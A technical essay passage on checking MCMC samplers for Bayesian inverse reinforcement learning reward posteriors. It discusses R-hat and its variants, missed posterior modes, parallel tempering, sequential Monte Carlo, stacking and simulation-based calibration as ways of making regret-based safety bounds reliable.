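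In the example with the correlated pairs, R* averaged 1.14 with one type of classifier and 1.27 with another, so it detected the failure that R-hat had missed when computed on each number separately. That example was artificial, and Lambert and Vehtari say it is less clear how such a failure would arise in practice. In a more realistic run on a 250-dimensional normal distribution, R* averaged 1.06 although R-hat was below 1.01 for every parameter. But bulk ESS was below 400 for 54% of the parameters, so the standard checks together would have detected the problem.

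R* has a clearer advantage over R-hat when there are many chains and only one differs. Lambert and Vehtari gave one chain a third of the standard deviation of the others. With 16 or more chains, the median R-hat fell below 1.01, because the chains that agreed diluted the effect of the one that differed. R* was still at least 1.10 with 32 chains. R-hat could fail in the same way if only one chain in 16 has found a region of high regret.

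However, R* varies with the random split into training and test draws, is slow to compute for models with thousands of parameters, and can miss faults after thinning. It would also falsely flag the two chains that differ only by a constant added to every reward, since a classifier could easily tell them apart. Training the classifier on the regrets of several policies would avoid this false alarm.

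### Many short chains

Graphics processors can run thousands of chains almost as quickly as one, which could suit preference-based methods such as Bayesian REX, where evaluating a reward function takes little computation. With that many chains, one draw from each after burn-in may be enough. R-hat doesn't work in this setting because, by the formula above, it stays over 1.01 unless each chain has an ESS of about 50, even if the chains have converged. In a test by Margossian and colleagues, 512 chains reached the target precision after a single draw each, but R-hat could remain above 1.01 even after 1,000.

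Their solution, nested R-hat, groups the chains into superchains. All the chains in a superchain start at the same point but then run independently, and the diagnostic compares the averages of the superchains. If a superchain contains M chains, the variance of its average has two parts:

$$\text{variance due to the starting point} \;+\; \frac{\text{random variance of one chain}}{M}$$

Adding chains to a superchain shrinks only the random part of the difference between superchains. If the superchains still differ, their starting points are probably still influencing the chains. With one draw per chain, the threshold for nested R-hat is √(1 + 1/M + τ), where M is the number of chains per superchain and τ is the tolerance for the influence of the starting point. With 16 superchains of 128 chains and τ = 0.0001, the threshold is about 1.004.

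Margossian and colleagues tested nested R-hat on six distributions. When it was within the limit, the errors were close to those expected from converged chains, though sometimes slightly larger. It correctly stayed high for a distribution with two well-separated modes. These tests concerned averages, so they don't show how well the method works for tail quantiles. The method also needs starting points that are spread widely compared with their distance from the target, so it wouldn't work if every chain started at the most probable reward function. Margossian and colleagues expect draws from the prior to provide enough spread.

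### Why no diagnostic can prove convergence

Some recent methods try to bound the distance between a chain and its target directly. *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2025) criticises ESS for describing only one chosen quantity. It builds on earlier methods that run pairs of chains with linked random numbers until they meet, then use the meeting times to estimate an upper limit on the distance. One such distance, total variation, is the largest error in the probability of any event, so a low limit on it would directly support a safety bound. But the limit is estimated from a finite number of pairs, and Margossian and colleagues note that it isn't always possible to design chains that meet quickly.

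Two results from October 2026 explain why checks based on a chain's output have limits. Austin Brown's *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) studies a sampler that draws every proposal from the same distribution. People use this sampler to correct approximate posteriors, such as those from variational inference. Brown proves that R-hat can be almost certain to pass even though every chain's average is wrong. Suppose a region contains 5% of the posterior, but only one proposal in a million lands there. Four chains of 10,000 steps have a 96% chance of never receiving such a proposal, and until they do, they behave exactly as if the region didn't exist.

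Matsui Smola (2026) proved more generally, in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, that no finite list of diagnostics can certify convergence. The proof treats each diagnostic as a comparison between an average under the chain's distribution and the same average under the target. Given m diagnostics, it moves probability between m + 2 separate regions. Keeping the total probability and all m averages unchanged imposes m + 1 linear equations on m + 2 unknowns, so some nonzero shift always satisfies them. The chain can therefore pass every diagnostic with the wrong distribution.

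A chain can match the posterior mean and still give the wrong bound. Suppose regret is 0, 1 or 2, with posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the only diagnostic checks the mean. A chain with probabilities of 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01 has the same mean, 0.5, but its 0.95-VaR is 1 instead of 2. Checking how often regret exceeds 1 would expose this error, but if regret could take more values, some other errors would pass both checks.

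A safety bound depends on only one quantile of the posterior, but checking the estimate of that quantile directly would require knowing its true value, which is what the chains are run to find. R-hat instead compares the chains with each other, so it can't detect an error they all share. In Matsui Smola's demonstration, four chains missed half of the target, yet over 30 repetitions R-hat never exceeded 1.0023 and the effective sample size never fell below 4,858.

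Matsui Smola also derived a limit on the remaining error that stays valid however often someone checks it. The limit requires an assumption about how far the chain's distribution can be from the target, and this assumption needs independent justification because passing the diagnostics doesn't establish it. Estimating that distance in the experiments also took independent draws from the target, which nobody has for a real reward posterior. A simulated problem with a known true reward does allow a different kind of test.

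## Reward posteriors with several separate modes

All the chains can easily miss the same region when the posterior has separate modes with little probability between them. Ramachandran and Amir expected most reward posteriors to have this shape, though they didn't test it. Their example of an expert who may value any of three states suggests why a reward posterior could have several modes.

Three explanations don't have to produce three modes, though. Choi and Kim describe the reward functions that make a given policy optimal by a set of linear inequalities. If three reward functions satisfy the inequalities, so does any average of them. For reward functions that satisfy them, the optimal Q-values are linear in the rewards, so the logarithm of the full Boltzmann likelihood is a linear function minus a convex one, and is therefore concave. This means the likelihood on a straight line between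 two of the explanations never falls below the lower of its two end values. With a uniform prior, a chain can move from one explanation to another without crossing a region of low probability.

Separate modes require either reward functions with different optimal policies or a prior with several modes. Ramachandran and Amir suggest such a prior for planning problems, with peaks at the lowest and highest possible reward of each state. With 16 states, this prior has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, peaks before any expert demonstrations are included.

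### Flat ridges

Much of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning takes the form of flat ridges, along which the reward changes but the likelihood doesn't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out their exact shape for a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, one who values randomness in the choice of actions as well as reward. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward function

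$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

then leads the demonstrator to follow exactly the policy π. Here λ is the weight on randomness and T gives the transition probabilities. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the reward function has 400 entries. The policy determines 300 of them, which leaves 100 free numbers however many demonstrations there are.

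This ridge doesn't affect a regret bound if the robot works in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Over a trajectory, the terms in v cancel except for its value at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Regret is the difference between two policies' returns, so it doesn't change along the ridge. In an environment with different transition probabilities, the terms no longer cancel and regret depends on v. Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant.

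*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity about the reward matters. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer to the question at hand. By this test, bounding regret requires knowing more about the reward than choosing a policy does. For example, a noiseless ranking of trajectories leaves the scale of the rewards unknown, which affects the regret but not the optimal policy.

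Ridges can also cause false alarms in R-hat, as with the two chains that differed only by a constant. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) represents each reward function by how probable it makes the demonstrated trajectories compared with randomly sampled ones, so equivalent reward functions map to the same point.

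### A barrier between two modes

A small invented example shows how separate modes arise. A person can take either of two routes to the same two doors. The person chooses the door on the first route, while chance decides on the second. We see the person take the first route ten times but never see which door they use.

Suppose each door has a reward between −1 and 1, and ignore discounting. The first route is worth the higher of the two rewards and the second is worth their average, so the first is better by half the difference. With β = 5 and rewards of 1 and −1, the ten choices have a probability of 0.993¹⁰, or about 0.94. Swapping the two rewards gives the same probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A chain can't get from one mode to the other without passing through equal rewards, where the likelihood is nearly 1,000 times lower. With 20 observations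 it would be about 900,000 times lower, but the extra observations still wouldn't show which door the person prefers.

A policy that always uses the first door has a regret of 0 in one mode and 2 in the other. The posterior mean hides this difference because it gives both doors the same value, and so it doesn't account for the person's preference for the first route. Choi and Kim found that even in a five-state chain, with a prior centred on the true reward, the posterior mean led to a different policy from the expert's.

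Asking the person to compare the two doors would largely remove one of the modes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations do, if the demonstrations don't already imply the answers.

A high β can create barriers even between similar reward functions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) used β = 50 to infer rewards that depend on history, such as a reward for bringing coffee to an office. They found that changing one part of the reward function at a time was often not enough to escape a local peak, so they used simulated annealing, which flattens the likelihood by raising it to the power 1/T and then gradually lowers T. In one task, T fell from 500,000 to a final value of 200, so at the end each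 of the 25,000 observed actions still counted as only 1/200 of an action.

The learned policies did at least as well as the noisy experts in all three grid worlds. But annealing returns a single best reward function, which can't be used to calculate a quantile.

### Demonstrators with different aims

Even with a perfect sampler, a safety bound can be misleading if the demonstrations come from people with different aims. Suppose 20 people want A and 10 want B, and each person's demonstration is three times as likely under their own aim as under the other. A posterior over a single reward function then favours A by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1. A third of the people want B, but B gets only about 0.002% of the probability, so it has no effect on a 0.95-VaR. The error comes from the model's assumption that everyone wants the same thing.

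Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, instead fit a mixture of several reward functions, each of which accounts for a share of the answers. In one of their tasks, a robot puts a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, and the other two usually hold cooked meals and toys, so people disagree about the best place. Pairwise comparisons can't always separate the members of such a mixture, so the robot asks people to rank K trajectories. Given enough rankings, the method can in general identify up to

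$$\left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

reward functions, which is two for rankings of six trajectories and six for rankings of eight.

In simulations with 100 pairs of experts, the error of the two-reward model fell over 15 rankings. The median error of a single-reward model barely changed, and its mean error grew. In user studies, 24 people took part in a lunar-lander task and 26 in the banana task. Choosing the most informative questions reduced the number of rankings needed in the lander task by about 35%. These experiments measured how well the model predicted further rankings, not whether it gave reliable bounds on regret. The method also requires the number of reward functions to be set in advance.

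*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a sampler that infers the number of reward functions. It builds on a model Choi and Kim introduced in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*. The data were 20 demonstrations in a 10 × 10 grid, half from a simulated expert who liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and half from one with the opposite preferences. After 500 passes through the data, the sampler had grouped every demonstration correctly.

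In separate runs of 300 passes, the sampler found three groups and scored 0.458 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping. It gave exactly this result for three settings of the prior, so the answer looked stable. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the chain was in an intermediate mode and needed more passes to escape. That is plausible, but they compared very few runs. The 500-pass run had settled on two groups after about 250 passes, so its random seed may also have mattered. Running several chains per setting would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

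The recovered rewards were also inaccurate, even though the grouping was correct. After scaling to length 1, the true and recovered weight vectors were 1.355 apart on average. Two unit vectors at that distance have a cosine of 1 − 1.355²/2, or about 0.08, so they are almost perpendicular. Flat ridges may explain part of the gap, since different weights can produce the same behaviour, but anyone computing regret from these weights would need to check whether this is so.

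One person can also change goals during a task. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows for this by assigning each step of a demonstration to one of a fixed number of reward functions.

### The effect of a missed mode on a bound

Suppose a reward posterior has two modes (the numbers are again invented). In mode A, which has 90% of the probability, the policy's regret is 0.1. In mode B, which has the other 10%, it is 5. The true 0.95-VaR is 5, because the probability that regret is at or below 0.1 is only 90%, but the estimate from a chain that never leaves mode A is 0.1.

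Now suppose each chain ends up in A with probability 0.9, depending on where it starts, and stays there. With four chains, all of them end up in A in 66% of runs (0.9⁴). In those runs, R-hat is close to 1 and the effective sample size can be high, but the bound is too low by a factor of 50. We need 29 chains for a 95% chance of finding B at least once, since 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05.

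If one of the four chains does reach B, R-hat shows that the chains disagree. Pooling their draws anyway would give B 25% of the probability instead of 10%. The 0.95-VaR would be 5, which is correct, but the 0.8-VaR would also be 5 when it should be 0.1.

Pooling can also produce a bound that is too low, even when a chain finds the dangerous mode. Suppose B still has 10% of the posterior but attracts only 2% of starting points. With 29 chains, there is a 44% chance that at least one finds B. If exactly one does, B supplies 3.4% of the pooled draws, which is less than the 5% needed to raise the 0.95-VaR, so the bound is still 0.1.

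Myers and colleagues ran 100 chains of 200 steps and kept only the last state of each. In a demonstration with two modes, many short chains covered both far more evenly than one long chain with the same total number of steps. But those modes differed only in which reward function came first, so each should get half the draws. If one mode held more of the posterior probability, even coverage would give the modes the wrong weights.

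Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the faster sampler in several recent experiments, does not solve the problem. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020) cites a result that, on a distribution with two modes, even an optimally tuned version mixes as poorly as a random walk. Runs are also often short. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 100 warm-up steps and 200 draws, usually thinned to 50, and restarted the sampler after every new demonstration.

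### Parallel tempering

Simulated tempering switches a single chain between the posterior and flattened versions of it. Parallel tempering instead runs a separate chain on each version, at a level t between 0 and 1:

$$P_t(R) \propto P(D \mid R)^{t}\, P(R)$$

At t = 0 this is the prior, and at t = 1 it is the posterior. In the example with the doors, the likelihood between the modes is nearly 1,000 times lower than at the peaks when t = 1, but only 31 times lower when t = 0.5 and about six times lower when t = 0.25. The algorithm, as *MCMC for a hyperbolic Bayesian inverse problem in traffic flow modelling* (2020) describes it, alternates between two kinds of move:

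1. Each chain takes ordinary Metropolis-Hastings steps at its own level.
2. Two chains, usually at neighbouring levels tᵢ and tⱼ, propose to swap their reward functions Rᵢ and Rⱼ. They accept with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \left[\frac{P(D \mid R_j)}{P(D \mid R_i)}\right]^{t_i - t_j}\right)$$

Only the draws at t = 1 go into the bound. The levels must be close enough together for chains to accept swaps reasonably often. *Uncertainty-Aware Sparse Identification of Dynamical Systems via Bayesian Model Averaging* (2026) multiplies t by a constant factor from one level to the next and adds a level at t = 0, which keeps the acceptance rates roughly equal.

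The swap rule preserves the distribution at every level, so parallel tempering gives each mode its correct weight in the long run. In a finite run, the precision of these weights depends on how often the chain at t = 1 changes modes. Estimating a weight of 10% with a standard error of two percentage points requires the equivalent of 225 independent draws (0.1 × 0.9/0.02²).

Each level needs its own likelihood calculations. If each step requires solving a planning problem that takes one second, ten levels of 10,000 steps take about 28 hours of computing, or just under three hours on ten processors. Swaps add almost no computing time, because the chains have already calculated both likelihoods. For Bayesian REX, which needs no planning, ten levels of 200,000 steps would take about 100 minutes on a laptop at the reported speed.

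Yao and colleagues doubt that tempering works well for large statistical models, because it is sensitive to tuning and its theoretical mixing rate falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows. It also doesn't help when two parts of the posterior are connected by a narrow passage rather than separated by a region of low probability. These objections matter less for a grid world with eight features than for a reward function with thousands of parameters.

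### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo moves a whole population of reward functions, usually known as particles, from the prior to the posterior:

1. Draw the particles from the prior.
2. Raise t slightly, and weight each particle by its likelihood to the power of the increase.
3. Resample the particles in proportion to their weights, so that likely ones multiply and unlikely ones disappear.
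4. Move each particle by a few Metropolis-Hastings steps at the new level, which separates the copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until t = 1.

Another version adds the demonstrations one at a time instead of raising t. As the number of particles grows, the share in each mode approaches that mode's true weight. Moving 1,000 particles five times at each of 20 levels requires solving 100,000 planning problems. Many processors can share this work because the particles move independently between resampling steps.

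The method can lose a mode early on. If 0.1% of the prior leads to a mode, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 initial particles starts in that region. Narrow modes can also be lost because they have little weight while t is low, and their particles may disappear before the likelihood increases their weight.

*Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) describes similar failures in drawing high-reward outputs from a generative model, where the reward is fixed and the outputs are uncertain. Sequential Monte Carlo failed when the initial samples missed rare, sharp regions of high reward, and chains that moved only locally became trapped. The paper proposes choosing the initial samples by parallel tempering.

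Planning can take less computation if the unknown is a goal rather than a full reward function. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), each particle holds a possible goal and a partial plan, which the algorithm can build on when it observes another action. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends the method by proposing new goals after every observation, so a goal missing from the initial particles can still be added later.

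### Stacking chains that don't mix

Yao and colleagues accept that the chains may never mix and look for a better way to combine them. They run many chains from widely spread starting points and, if there are a lot of them, group those that agree. They then choose weights for the groups by testing how well each predicts data that it hasn't used. Let pₖ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) be the probability that group k gives to observation i after learning from all the others. Apart from a small adjustment that stabilises them, the weights wₖ maximise

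$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

To leave out each observation in turn, the method reweights the existing draws instead of rerunning the chains each time. It gives more weight to draws under which the omitted observation was unlikely. This takes very little computation compared with the sampling. For reward posteriors, no new planning problems have to be solved if the sampler has stored the likelihood of each demonstrated action.

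Yao and colleagues make clear that stacking weights are not the posterior weights of the modes. In one test, half the data was centred near 10 and half near −10, but the model allowed only one centre. With 100 data points, the posterior put nearly all its probability on one side, while stacking gave that side a weight of 0.52 and predicted new data much better. If the two centres represented two groups of people, the stacking weights would estimate each group's size well, but they wouldn't support a claim that regret is below some value with 95% posterior probability.

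Safety bounds face a more serious difficulty when modes predict the demonstrations equally well but differ in regret, as in the two-door example. The data can't determine the stacking weights there, and the stabilising adjustment pulls them towards equality if the groups have equal effective sample sizes. Stacking could then give each door's mode 50% even if the prior gave one of them 90% of the probability. Yao and colleagues also recommend adding chains only until predictions stop improving, since they see no need to find every mode that makes the same predictions. An analyst following that rule could stop after finding one door's mode and miss the regret of 2 in the other.

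When the weights are unreliable, an analyst can calculate the 0.95-VaR separately within each mode that the chains have found and report the highest. Regret is at or below this number with at least 95% probability in each of those modes, and therefore also in their mixture, whatever the weights. In the example with modes A and B, the bound would correctly be 5. It would also be 5 if B had only a millionth of the probability, so the robot might ask for many unnecessary demonstrations. If no chain had found B, the bound would still be 0.1.

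## Testing a reward sampler by simulation-based calibration

Testing a sampler on a simulated problem can reveal a mode that every chain has missed, which comparing the chains can't do, because the tester chooses the true reward function. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) relies on this knowledge of the true reward function. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, designed it for any method that produces draws from a posterior, whether by running a Markov chain or by approximation.

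### Ranking the true value among the draws

For a reward posterior, the steps are:

1. Draw a "true" reward function R̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations D by the assumed demonstrator, acting under R̃.
3. Run the sampler on D and keep L roughly independent draws.
4. Choose a number to compare, such as the reward of one state, and count how many of the draws have a lower value than R̃. This count is the rank of the true value, from 0 to L.
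5. Repeat for many simulated problems and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, all ranks are equally likely. The proof starts from two ways of writing the probability of the pair (R̃, D):

$$P(\tilde R)\,P(D \mid \tilde R) = P(D)\,P(\tilde R \mid D)$$

The left side describes steps 1 and 2. The right side describes drawing D first and then drawing R̃ from the reward posterior for D. Both produce pairs with the same distribution, so for any given D, the true reward function is a draw from the posterior. A correct sampler takes its L draws independently from that same posterior. The true value and the L sampled values are then interchangeable, so the true value has each possible rank with probability 1/(L + 1).

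The test needs many problems because a single one proves little. Even with a correct sampler, the true regret should exceed the 0.95-VaR in about one problem out of 20, and with a sampler whose posteriors are far too wide, it might never exceed it.

### What the histogram shows

A U-shaped histogram means the true value lies above or below nearly all the draws too often, so the posteriors are too narrow. Correlated draws also cause spikes at the ends. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide. A slope means the draws are biased. If they are too low, the true value exceeds too many of them and the histogram rises to the right.

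When the ranked quantity is regret, the right-hand end of the histogram matters most. Too many high ranks, whether from a U shape or a slope, mean the true regret exceeds the bound too often. A hump means only that the bound is higher than necessary.

Talts and colleagues tried the test on several faulty computations. In a linear regression, they simulated slopes with a standard deviation of 10 but fitted a model whose prior had a standard deviation of 1, and the ranks formed a U shape. In the eight-schools problem, the posterior narrows into a funnel where the schools barely differ. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo rarely explored the funnel properly, so its draws overstated the differences between schools. After they rewrote the model to remove the funnel, the ranks became uniform. A variational method put the slope of a simple regression far too low, although Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed the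 test on the same kind of model.

The remaining fault was harder to see. The researchers used a method based on Laplace approximations to estimate HIV prevalence from simulated surveys modelled on one in Kenya. The histogram of ranks from 1,000 simulations looked flat, but a plot of the cumulative share of ranks showed slightly too many low ones, which meant the estimates were slightly too high. The researchers still considered the method good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%, where surveys would find almost no cases.

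A full set of ranks can reveal errors that interval coverage misses. *Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a neural approximation for inferring the parameters of an Ebola epidemic. The approximation's intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, but the ranks of three parameters were not uniform across 2,000 simulated epidemics.

### Ranking the regret of a policy

To test a safety bound, the tester can rank the evaluated policy's true regret among its regrets under the sampled reward functions. With 99 draws, there are 100 possible ranks. If the sampler is correct, the true regret exceeds the 95th-lowest draw in 5% of problems and the highest draw in 1%, so counting these cases tests the 0.95-VaR and the 0.99-VaR directly. Brown and Niekum's 200-world accuracy test was a partial version of this check that used optimal demonstrators instead of ones who followed the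 assumed model. For a lower bound on return, as in Bayesian REX, the tester counts the lowest ranks instead.

This test can detect the missed mode that R-hat could not. In the earlier example, each chain had a 90% chance of missing a high-regret mode that held 10% of the posterior. If every simulated problem had such a posterior, the true reward function would be in the high-regret mode 10% of the time, and a single chain would miss that mode in 90% of those cases. The true regret would therefore exceed every draw in at least 9% of problems instead of 1%. The chain must start as it would in real use, because starting it at the true reward function would hide this fault.

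The policy must not depend on the true reward function except through the demonstrations. It can be fixed in advance, or the robot can learn a new one from each simulated set of demonstrations. If the robot uses sampled reward functions to choose the policy, the ranking needs a fresh set of draws, because the policy tends to have less regret under the draws used to choose it than under the true reward function.

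Regret is often exactly zero, which creates ties. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, break them by choosing at random among the tied positions. If the true regret exceeds three draws and equals two others, its rank is 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Without random tie-breaking, even a correct sampler would fail the test. For example, if the policy had no regret in 60% of problems, at least 60% of the ranks would be 0. Rounding errors can hide ties, so it's best to treat regrets as equal if they differ by less than the planning algorithm's tolerance.

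Correlated draws can also make a correct sampler fail the test. If 495 draws are equivalent to only 50 independent ones, the true regret exceeds all of them in about 2% of problems (1/51) instead of 0.2% (1/496). Talts and colleagues calculate the effective sample size of the ranked quantity in each problem, run the chain longer if it is below L, and then thin the chain to L draws. A sampler that passes with these adjustments could still give imprecise bounds in real use if its chains were shorter, so those chains also need an effective sample size of at least L.

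### How many simulated problems it takes

Let p be the intended failure rate of a bound and p′ its actual failure rate. Under a correct sampler, the share of failures in n problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The expected excess p′ − p equals three standard errors when

$$n = \frac{9\,p(1-p)}{(p'-p)^2}$$

This formula is standard statistics, but the figures calculated from it here don't come from the SBC papers. Detecting that a 5% tail is really 10% takes 9 × 0.0475/0.0025 = 171 problems, and detecting that a 1% tail is really 2% takes 9 × 0.0099/0.0001 = 891. Errors of this size are plausible. If a sampler misses the 5% of the posterior with the highest regrets, its 0.95-VaR covers only 95% of the remaining 95%, or about 90% of the posterior.

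With these numbers of problems, the observed excess has only about an even chance of reaching three standard errors. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 430 and 2,280 problems respectively. Large errors show up much sooner. If three of the first seven bounds failed, the tester could already suspect the sampler, because a correct one would produce at least that many failures only about 0.4% of the time.

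Each problem needs its own chain. The table gives estimated computing times, based on the seconds per effective draw that Bajgar and colleagues measured for PolicyWalk and their own sampler, ValueWalk. The estimates are for 99 effective draws per problem and exclude warm-up.

| States | PolicyWalk, 171 problems | PolicyWalk, 891 problems | ValueWalk, 171 problems | ValueWalk, 891 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
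| 9 | 4 hours | 21 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| 36 | 42 hours | 9 days | 3 hours | 17 hours |
| 144 | 48 days | 252 days | 4 hours | 19 hours |

In control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft, one ValueWalk run took 2 to 19 hours on a graphics processor, so 171 runs would take 14 to 135 days.

The problems are independent, so many processors can share the work. Talts and colleagues ran their examples on computing clusters in a few hours at most. Using 19 draws per problem instead of 99 would also reduce the computation, since the true regret should exceed the highest of 19 draws in 5% of problems. But each chain would still need its warm-up, and Modrák and colleagues say that checking a chain's convergence typically requires an effective sample size of at least 100.

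Testing Bayesian REX would take fairly little compute. For each problem, the tester could keep the 12 recorded games, draw weights from the prior, simulate the 66 preferences and rerun the sampler. At ten minutes per chain of 200,000 steps, 171 problems would take about 29 hours on one laptop, though getting enough effective draws might require longer chains. Because the prior depends on which game ranks lowest, the tester would have to choose that game in advance and use it for every problem.

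Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that applies rank-based SBC to a reward posterior. The closest was *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which checks how often 90% intervals contain the true rewards in simulated grid worlds. Researchers use SBC in other fields. For example, *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) uses it to test a method for fitting models of human cognition.

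### Errors that average out

SBC averages over all the problems the prior can generate, but the user of a safety bound has one particular set of demonstrations. If a sampler's 95% bound failed 10% of the time on one-tenth of problems and 5% of the time on the rest, its overall failure rate would be 5.5%. Detecting the 0.5-point excess over the nominal 5% would take about 17,100 problems by the formula above.

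Errors can also cancel completely. If a 95% bound never failed in half of the problems and failed 10% of the time in the other half, its average failure rate would be exactly right. Modrák and colleagues proved that if the ranks are uniform overall but the posterior of the ranked quantity is wrong, the ranks must be non-uniform for some subset of the simulated data sets. A tester could look for such a subset by grouping the problems, for example by how many states the demonstrations visit, but each group would contain fewer problems.

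Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, condition the test on the observed data instead. For a reward posterior, their method would work as follows:

1. Draw a "true" reward function R̃ from the posterior for the real demonstrations.
2. Simulate further demonstrations under R̃.
3. Run the sampler on the real and simulated demonstrations together, and rank R̃ among the draws.

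The proof is the same as before, with the posterior for the real demonstrations taking the place of the prior.

In one experiment, Säilynoja and colleagues tested two mathematically equivalent versions of a model for data in 50 groups. Ordinary SBC detected no problem in either version after 500 simulations. When they conditioned the test on a data set with large differences between groups, one version failed, and when the differences were small, the other did. R-hat and other standard checks also gave warnings in these cases, but they didn't show the direction or size of the bias.

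Conditioning can also show that a fault doesn't matter for the data at hand. In a model of hare and lynx populations, ordinary SBC indicated a problem that disappeared when the researchers conditioned on historical records of fur pelts. The conditioned test was also faster because it avoided many unrealistic simulated histories that were hard to fit. It ran 500 simulations in 2.5 hours, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours to run 250.

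A sampler that always misses the same mode would pass conditioned SBC, because the test draws its "true" reward functions from the sampler itself. None would come from the missed mode, and the sampler would behave exactly like a correct sampler for a prior that excluded that mode, so the ranks would be uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased method would remain consistent as it receives more data, but this sampler would. Ordinary SBC draws true reward functions from the whole prior, including the missed mode, so it's worth running both tests.

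### Errors that some quantities cannot detect

A sampler that ignores the demonstrations and returns draws from the prior passes SBC for any quantity that depends only on the reward function, such as the regret of a fixed policy. The true reward function also comes from the prior, so it is interchangeable with the draws. Testing the regret of a policy learned from the demonstrations would detect the fault. That policy should have less regret under the true reward function than under random ones, so the true regret would rank too low among the sampled regrets.

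Modrák and colleagues recommend also ranking the likelihood, P(D | R). The reward function that generated the demonstrations usually makes them more probable than a random one does, so if the sampler returned the prior, the true likelihood would rank too high. In a test on a model with two unknown means and three observations, they replaced the posterior with the prior. The ranks of the means looked uniform, but the ranks of the likelihood were clearly non-uniform after a handful of simulations. In a separate test, ranking the likelihood also detected that a sampler had ignored the correlation between the means, which ranking each mean individually could not detect. Most reward samplers already compute the likelihood at every step, so ranking it would add almost no computation.

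The likelihood is slow to detect some errors. When a sampler ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of the full data showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored observation revealed the problem much sooner. In another example, a wrong exponent in a change of variables distorted the prior. The prior density was among the quickest quantities to reveal this error, while the likelihood was slow.

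ValueWalk draws Q-values and converts them to rewards, and this change of variables adds a determinant to its formula for the prior. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. Ranking the prior density in many simulated problems would test whether this holds more generally.

In theory, testers could detect any error with a single quantity, the ratio of the correct posterior density to the density the sampler produces. But calculating it requires the correct posterior, so they have to choose several imperfect quantities instead.

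### Using a classifier instead of ranks

Each additional quantity tested raises the risk of a false alarm, and correcting for this makes the tests less sensitive. Ranking one number at a time can also miss errors in how several numbers vary together. In *Discriminative Calibration*, Yao and Domke (2023) train a classifier to distinguish the true parameters from the sampler's draws. For a reward posterior, the classifier would see the simulated demonstrations paired with either the true reward function or a sampled one. It would be trained on some problems and tested on others, and the sampler would be faulty if the classifier did better than chance on the test problems. The method repeatedly shuffles the labels within each test problem to measure how well the classifier could do by chance, which keeps the test valid even if the classifier is poor.

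R*, the earlier classifier-based diagnostic, compares chains only with each other, so it misses errors they share, which a comparison with the truth can find. In experiments with normal distributions, Yao and Domke found that their classifier detected faults more often than the rank test, and sometimes matched a rank test that used ten times as many simulations. Their classifier can also use all the draws from a chain without thinning, provided it scores each draw separately and so can't exploit the correlation between draws. Like ordinary SBC, it averages over simulated data sets.

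The classifier's performance also gives an estimate of the distance between the sampler's distribution and the posterior, but a small distance doesn't guarantee an accurate tail. Yao and Domke tested several approximations to a posterior over 14 cosmological parameters. They measured this distance as a Jensen-Shannon divergence and found values between 0.013 and 0.076, which they described as small. A sampler that misses 5% of the posterior but is otherwise perfect has a divergence of about 0.018. If the missing part contains the highest regrets, a 95% bound will fail about twice as often as intended. For a safety bound, it may be better to give the classifier only the regrets of a few policies, so that it focuses on errors that affect the bound.

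### A wrong model of the demonstrator

SBC can't detect a wrong model of the demonstrator, because it simulates the demonstrations from the same model that the sampler assumes. A correct sampler that assumed β = 50 would therefore pass, even though Brown and Niekum's bounds often failed at that setting when the demonstrators were less reliable.

A tester can measure how much a suspected mistake matters by simulating demonstrators who follow one model while the sampler assumes another. Talts and colleagues did the same with mismatched priors. Finding out which mistakes people actually make requires real data.

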